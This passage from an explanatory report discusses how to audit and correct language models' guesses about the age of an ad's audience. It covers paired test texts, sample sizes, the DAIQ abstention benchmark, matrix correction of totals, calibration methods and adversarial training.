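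OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rates, either overall or by age. Rates by age would show whether the mistakes mainly affect people just over 18, as one might expect, or also older adults with interests that the system associates with teenagers. Complaints can't replace these rates, because they come only from users who choose to complain. They also mostly concern adults taken for minors, since a 16-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has little reason to report it.

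## Auditing and correcting the guesses

An audit that measures error rates by age would be more useful if it also showed what causes the errors. The climate audit couldn't show this because it used only a few ads, which differed in many ways at once. A better audit would use more texts and control more tightly how they differ, which existing technology allows. Its results would also help correct the guesses, since several correction methods start from a model's measured error rates.

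### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor could start from something like the Schrader ad and write versions that differ in only one respect.

| | Climate | Drug prices |
|---|---|---|
| No age cue | "Tell your representative to act on climate" | "Tell your representative to act on drug prices" |
| Explicit age cue | "Retirees: tell your representative to act on climate" | "Retirees: tell your representative to act on drug prices" |

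Versions in the same row differ only in subject, and versions in the same column differ only in age cue. If a model labels the first climate version "young" and the drug-price version beside it "late working", the subject caused the difference. If it still labels the climate ad "young" when the ad addresses retirees, its association between climate and youth is strong enough to override a plain statement of the audience.

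A difference in one pair could be due to chance, so the audit needs many pairs. Only the pairs whose two versions get different answers are informative. Suppose 25 of 96 pairs get different answers, and the climate version gets the younger answer in 20 of those. If the subject had no consistent effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about four times in a thousand.

Swapping the subject usually changes other things too, such as how urgent or partisan the text sounds. The auditor should therefore use several subjects and several sentence patterns, so that no single awkward phrase decides the result. Running the same few texts repeatedly, as Lee did with three exam answers, doesn't solve this problem. Lee also presented the answers in six different orders so that a preference for one position would not distort the results, and that precaution is worth copying.

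Paired texts show whether the subject changes the guess, but not whether the change is a mistake. Ads about drug prices, for example, may in fact go to older people more often. To measure errors, the auditor also needs texts with a known intended audience, which could come from the targeting records that Meta shares with researchers. The auditor could also pay copywriters to write for a stated age group, though they may bring their own age stereotypes.

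The test set should contain the same number of texts for each age group, with the same mix of subjects, such as 24 texts on each of four subjects, or 96 per group. The subject would then not help predict age, so a model that relied on it alone would do no better than chance. This would probably understate the model's accuracy on ordinary ads, where the subject does help predict age. To estimate that accuracy, the auditor could measure recall on a separate, representative sample for each group, then average the results, weighting each group by its share of real ads.

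Finally, the auditor should ask each question twice, once as a forced choice and once with "unclear" as an option. When a text gives little evidence of its audience's age, the forced choice shows which age group the model favours, and the second version shows whether it will answer "unclear" instead of guessing.

### How many texts an audit needs

The usual formula for the number of texts per group is:

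n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

In this formula, p is the expected recall, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The auditor doesn't know the recall in advance, so the safe choice is p = 0.5, which requires the most texts. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 texts.

| Texts per age group | Margin of error on recall |
|---|---|
| 6 | about 40 points |
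| 24 | about 20 points |
| 96 | about 10 points |
| 384 | about 5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many texts. Comparing two groups also takes more texts, because both recall figures are uncertain. With 96 texts in each group, the margin on the difference is about 14 points, and reducing it to 10 would take 192 in each. But 96 would be plenty to confirm a gap as large as the 55 points between young adults and seniors in the climate audit.

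Islam and Goldwasser's filter kept six senior ads out of 21,372. At that rate, an auditor would need to start with about 342,000 ads to find 96 senior ads. Targeting records are a more practical source because they also identify ads that were meant for seniors but reached some younger people.

### DAIQ: whether models decline to guess

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models abstain from guessing, but it did not include age. It gave 18 models 212 questions that contain no explicit information about the person asking. The questions came from an existing benchmark and covered education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, excluding any with names, pronouns or culturally specific references. The models had to infer five traits of the asker, each with two options: gender (male or female), race (Black or White), income (low or high),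 location (urban or rural) and education (low or high).

The main measure is the response rate:

response rate for a trait = questions for which the model named a value / all questions

Answers such as "unknown" or "cannot be determined" count as abstentions. Panda and colleagues treat zero guesses as the ideal, because nothing in the questions justifies a guess. In their example, a model inferred from the question "What should I know before going on a cruise?" that the person asking was a white, urban, well-educated woman with a high income. It based the gender on women's supposed preference for planning ahead and the location on the distance from cruise terminals.

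GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly 100% of the time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Size doesn't explain the difference, since some mid-sized models guessed more often than larger ones. Some models tended to abstain only on certain traits. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, rarely guessed gender or race but guessed education for more than 95% of the questions.

Most models that guessed gender also favoured "male", and nearly all guesses were "White" for race and "urban" for location. The pattern held when Panda and colleagues changed the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They conclude that the models fall back on assumptions about the population. A model that did the same with age would default to whichever age group it treats as typical, which is a different problem from linking a subject to an age.

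The response rates partly measure how well the models followed instructions. The prompt told them to "decide on the best options" and listed no "unknown" option, so a model that named a gender was following the prompt. GPT-5's results show that a model could abstain, but not that GPT-4.1 Mini would guess a gender without being asked.

Panda and colleagues then added an instruction not to rely on stereotypes, generalisations or vague language, and to answer "Unknown" when there were no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, without retraining. The remaining guesses were mostly about education, and Claude 3.5 Haiku made more of them than the other models. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of warning against stereotypes from the effect of allowing "Unknown". If allowing "Unknown" is enough by itself, anyone could fix much of the problem by adding "unclear" to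 the list of options.

These results may not carry over to age, because some of the questions are neutral about gender or race but not about age, such as "How can I start saving for retirement?" and "How can I apply for university scholarships?" A model that guessed an age from either question would be relying on the topic, and it might well be right. A version of DAIQ for age would need a new set of questions, including some that contain real evidence of age.

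### What abstention costs

Every DAIQ question is supposed to be neutral, so a model that always answered "Unknown" would get a perfect score. Such a model would be useless for studying ads, but the test can't measure that.

The climate audit gives some idea of the trade-off. If o1-preview had declined to answer for the four senior ads it misread and had answered the rest as before, 22 of its 26 "young" answers would have been right (85%), instead of 22 of 29 (76%). But its recall for seniors would still be two out of six, because an abstention doesn't identify anyone. A summary of only the answered ads would also still leave out most of the senior audience.

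A real model would probably not abstain so selectively. If o1-preview had abstained whenever an ad lacked an explicit age cue, it would also have lost its correct answers on the Formula 1 and Colorado ads, and probably most of its other correct answers. An audit should therefore report, for each age group, how many texts the model answered and how many of those answers were right.

Another approach is to let the model answer only when it is confident, but the confidence ratings in Lee's study were too unreliable for that. A rule based on the text is easier to check. For example, the prompt could require the model to quote the words that indicate an age and to answer "unclear" if it can't find any.

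### When a guess is legitimate

Abstaining is clearly right when a text has no evidence of its audience's age and nobody needs a guess. Even when nobody requests a guess, a model may make a hidden one that shapes what users read, and *DAIQ* gives weak evidence of this. Panda and colleagues compared three models' ordinary answers with their answers to users who had stated a gender. The ordinary answers were slightly closer to those for the gender the model had guessed, but the differences were only 0.01 to 0.03 on the paper's distance measure.

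*Personalization Without Stereotyping* sets the rule that a model should tailor its answer to a person's age or gender only when the user asks. Even then, the benchmark adapts answers only to children and adults. It has no category for older people because deciding how to adapt an answer for them would require assumptions about their abilities, and those assumptions may be stereotypes.

The rule works well for chatbot conversations, where the model can also ask the user's age. It works less well for age checks, because a child is unlikely to ask for extra restrictions. A system that protects children may therefore have to guess without being asked, which is a reason to require published error rates and an easy way to appeal. In audience research, the researcher has asked for the guess and a wrong one affects no individual directly, so the main requirement is to report errors honestly.

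Correcting a model's guess about age solves only part of the problem, because a model given the right age can still stereotype. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* gave speech models the speaker's age or gender in words. The models got better at tailoring answers on request, but they also chose stereotypical continuations of a conversation more often in a test where age and gender were irrelevant.

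### Correcting the totals

A researcher who wants to know how many ads each age group received doesn't need every guess to be right. If the errors follow a known pattern, the researcher can work backwards from the model's totals to the true ones.

The table shows the expected result if o1-preview sorted 1,000 new ads with the same error rates as in the climate audit. The invented set has 300 young, 300 early working, 200 late working and 200 senior ads. Some sums are off by one because of rounding.

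| True audience | Ads | Model answers young | Early working | Late working | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 300 | 264 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Early working | 300 | 15 | 271 | 15 | 0 |
| Late working | 200 | 0 | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| Senior | 200 | 100 | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| Total | 1,000 | 379 | 345 | 210 | 67 |

The model would label 379 ads as aimed at young adults, 26% too many, and 67 as aimed at seniors, a third of the true number. Someone who saw only these totals would conclude that climate campaigns mostly ignore older people.

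To correct the totals, write the error rates as a matrix C, in which each column shows how the model's answers divide for one true group. If p is the list of true totals and m is the list of reported totals, then:

m = C × p, so p = C⁻¹ × m

C⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix C and undoes its effect. In this example, we can do the first step by hand. Only senior ads got the answer "senior", and a third of them did, so the 67 "senior" answers imply 200 senior ads. Those 200 ads would also have produced 100 "young" answers and 33 "late working" ones. Subtracting these leaves three equations with three unknowns, and solving them gives 300, 300 and 200.

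For a single group, the correction reduces to a formula that *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses to correct for the errors of the model that scores the answers:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For seniors, that is (0.067 − 0) / (0.333 − 0), or 20% of the ads.

The correction recovers the totals but doesn't fix any individual guess. The researcher knows that about 100 of the 379 "young" ads were really for seniors, but not which ones. Each "young" ad has a 26% chance of being a senior ad and a 70% chance of being a young one, so "young" is still the best guess for each one.

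In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the matrix method on six ordered categories, which resemble age groups because errors tend to fall in neighbouring categories. They simulated 1,000 conference papers and a judge that scored too many of them near the middle. The judge put an average of 312 papers in a category that contained 250. The correction used error rates estimated from 200 papers with known scores and brought the average down to 265. The corrected figures varied more between simulations than the raw ones because the estimated error rates added uncertainty.

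Corrections can be large in practice. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 British police logs. The model flagged homelessness in 9.7% of incidents, but adjusting for its errors lowered the estimate to 2.9%. Neither that study nor the simulation tested guesses about age.

### Why six senior ads can't support the correction

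The calculation above treats the senior recall of one third as exact, but the audit measured it on only six ads, and its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 70%. The 67 "senior" answers would correspond to about 95 senior ads if the true recall were 70%, and about 690 if it were just under 10%. The true number could therefore be less than half the corrected total or more than three times as high.

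The false positive rate is also uncertain. The model never answered "senior" on the 115 ads for younger groups, but the true rate could be as high as about 3%. If it were 3% and recall were still one third, the corrected total would fall from 200 to about 114.

An audit with 96 senior ads would help a lot. If the model recognised 32 of them, the interval for recall would run from about 25% to 43%, and the corrected total from about 154 to 270. The range for the total would still be wide because dividing by a low recall magnifies any error in the recall estimate. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, found that the matrix method gave reasonable estimates when recall was above 80% but became much less precise below that. In the climate audit, recall was below 80% for both of the oldest groups.

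The method also assumes that the error rates stay the same on the new ads. They can do so even if the mix of age groups changes, which is an advantage over some other corrections, but they are unlikely to if the texts change. The two senior ads that o1-preview identified were about fitness programmes and COVID-19. If the 200 new senior ads were all about climate legislation, the model might identify almost none of them, and dividing by one third would leave the total far too low. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for different kinds of text. Here that would mean measuring them for each subject, which would require even more labelled ads.

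With errors this frequent, a researcher who can look up the true audience of a random sample of ads may not need the model, and can instead count the ads with a senior audience. Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that, with a senior recall of one third and a true share of 20%, the correction needs 2.5 times as many labelled ads as a direct count to be equally precise. That comparison already assumes an unlimited supply of unlabelled ads, so classifying more of them wouldn't help. If a model has the same error rate for both answers, the correction can be more precise than a direct count only when the model is right more than about 85% of the time.

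Even perfectly corrected totals describe only the ads or users in the collection. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) adjusts for the fact that some age groups use a platform less than others. It estimates how likely people of each age and gender are to be on the platform, and weights the results accordingly. This weighting does not correct the model's classification errors, such as counting a senior as young.

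### Removing a preference for some answers

Other methods adjust the model's probabilities before it picks an answer, so they can change individual guesses. Contextual calibration is the simplest of them. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies it to ordered categories, in these steps:

1. Keep the instructions and the list of options, but replace the text with "N/A".
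2. Record the probability that the model gives each option when it has nothing to read.
3. Divide the model's probabilities for the real text by these figures.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

In an invented example, a model given "N/A" instead of an ad puts 40% on "young", 30% on "early working", 20% on "late working" and 10% on "senior". For a real ad, it gives 45%, 25%, 15% and 15%. Dividing the second set by the first and rescaling the results to total 100% lifts "senior" from 15% to about 36%. It now ranks first because the ad raised its probability the most proportionally. This correction requires the model's probabilities, which a written answer doesn't provide.

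Age groups with longer names are also penalised, because a model generates a name like "late working age" in several pieces and the probabilities of the pieces are multiplied. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) solves this by taking the geometric mean of those probabilities before calibrating.

Contextual calibration would probably not have corrected o1-preview's preference for "young" in the climate audit, because it removes a preference that the model has before reading anything, and this one seems to have come from particular content. A variant, domain-context calibration, replaces the text with random words from the same field instead of "N/A". With words from climate ads, it would measure how far the vocabulary alone moves the model towards "young". That is closer to the problem, but correcting for it would also remove any real evidence of age in the vocabulary.

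Batch calibration divides the model's probabilities for each text by its average probabilities over many real texts. This works best when the groups are about equally common. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) uses the method but notes that it lowers accuracy when one group is much more common than the others. In the climate audit, o1-preview answered "senior" for under 2% of the ads. If its average probabilities were similar, the method would multiply every "senior" probability by about 60 before rescaling. Only 5% of the ads were for seniors, so this would probably create many false "senior" answers. The version in *AnyJev Technical Report* removes only part of the model's preference for some groups, which would reduce the multiplier here to about 22.

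Balanced answers can still be wrong. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) studied cases in which a model chose the same one of two answers almost every time. Batch calibration restored balance in all 298 of these cases but accuracy in only 207.

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, explain why such methods have limits. In terms of log-odds, they all add a constant:

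corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + b

This correction makes an answer easier or harder to reach but keeps the texts in the same order, so it can't help if the model ranks them backwards. Gundem and colleagues therefore also use a few labelled examples to learn a multiplier, w, for the model's log-odds. A negative w reverses that order. In their most striking result, one model's accuracy at sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 25% to 44%.

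They did not test age. Reversing all of o1-preview's "young" answers for the climate ads would do more harm than good, because those answers were right 76% of the time. But if the model treated the request to lobby a congressman as a sign of youth, it probably had that one cue backwards, since older people are more likely to have contacted an official.

The closest test on age is *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* (2016), which predates current language models and inferred ages from the accounts people followed rather than from text. Its labelled sample had too many young people, who reveal their age more often, and too many grandparents and retirees. The researchers used Bayes' rule to keep the sample's age mix from distorting the results, and report that recall was fairly stable across age groups. This suggests that adjusting for base rates can help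 with age, at least when there is a lot of evidence about each person.

### A separate threshold for each group

An auditor who is more concerned about failing to identify seniors than about mislabeling younger people could make the model choose "senior" more often in a forced choice, for example by doubling every "senior" probability before it chooses. This would raise recall for seniors but also misplace more younger people as seniors.

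*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the source of one of the climate audit's fairness measures, also uses a separate threshold for each group. In that paper, the decision-maker already knows each person's group and can apply that group's threshold. When the model has to guess the age group, a threshold can only apply to the guess, so it affects everyone.

A threshold is useful only if something in the texts leads the model to rate seniors' ads differently from other people's. In the invented activism ads from earlier, the model had only the subject to go on, so it gave every reader a 35% chance of being young and a 20% chance of being a senior. Doubling the "senior" figure raises it to 40%, so the model now labels all 100 readers "senior". Recall for seniors rises from zero to 100%, recall for the young falls from 100% to zero, and accuracy falls from 35% to 20%.

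### Training a model to ignore the subject

Thresholds and calibration don't change the model's associations, but training can, most simply through the choice of examples. With balanced data, every age group has the same number of texts on each subject, so a model can't learn to predict age from the subject. With counterfactual data, the researcher copies each text, swaps the subject and keeps the age label, so that a climate ad and a pension ad can both be labeled as written for retirees. Both methods need enough texts that pair an age group with an unusual subject, which ordinary collections lack.

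Adversarial training is meant to stop a classifier from relying on topic cues, without the need to collect new texts. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, used it to guess people's native language from their English. An ordinary classifier trained on Reddit posts was right 52.5% of the time on the forums about Europe that had supplied its training data, but only 25.7% of the time on other forums. It had learned to associate mentions of Sweden with Swedish writers. Assuming that people who mention climate activism are young is the same kind of shortcut.

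Their system has an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and two classifiers that read those numbers. One predicts the native language, and the other, called the adversary, predicts the topic. Training goes as follows:

1. Find the words most strongly linked to each language, such as "Sweden" and "Stockholm" for Swedish, and use them to score how much each text reflects each language's typical topics.
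2. Train the encoder and the language classifier together in the normal way.
3. Freeze the encoder, and train the adversary to predict the topic scores from the encoder's numbers.
4. Freeze the adversary, and retrain the encoder so that the language classifier still succeeds but the adversary can do no better than rate all topics as equally likely.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, adding a new adversary each time and keeping the old ones.

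The last step is necessary because the encoder, when trained against a single adversary, still kept information about the topic in a form that adversary couldn't detect but a newly trained one could. With many adversaries, there are fewer forms in which this information can go undetected.

In the best result, on student essays by speakers of eleven languages, the adversarial system's accuracy was 61.9% on essay questions that had appeared in training and 60.4% on questions that had not. A simpler classifier that used only features of style fell from 55.3% to 50.9%. The adversarial system's small drop suggests that it relied little on the subject of the essays. Kumar and colleagues did not test age.

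Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, urge caution about adversarial training. They tried to remove information about writers' demographics, not about topics. Their adversary ended up guessing at chance level, which should have meant the information was gone, but a new classifier trained on the same encoded texts could still recover much of it. Anyone who uses adversarial training should therefore test the result with a fresh classifier. Researchers similarly need to check whether steering has removed a model's estimate of age or only hidden it.

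Age is also a harder case than native language, because it is less clear which topics a model should ignore. People do write about school, work and retirement at different ages, whereas someone who mentions Sweden need not be a native speaker of Swedish. Removing every topic linked to age would discard good evidence along with the stereotypes. The loss would be worst for ads, because their polished style gives a model few other clues. A more careful version would target only links that data show to be exaggerated, such as the one between climate action and people under 25.

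No one is known to have applied any of these corrections to the four misread senior ads. Islam and Goldwasser call for fairer and more inclusive targeting methods but did not test one. The simplest experiment would be to give a current model the same 121 ads with "unclear" as an option. If it chose "unclear" for the clean-water ad but still matched the internship ad to young adults, the prompt change would have fixed one error without losing a justified answer.
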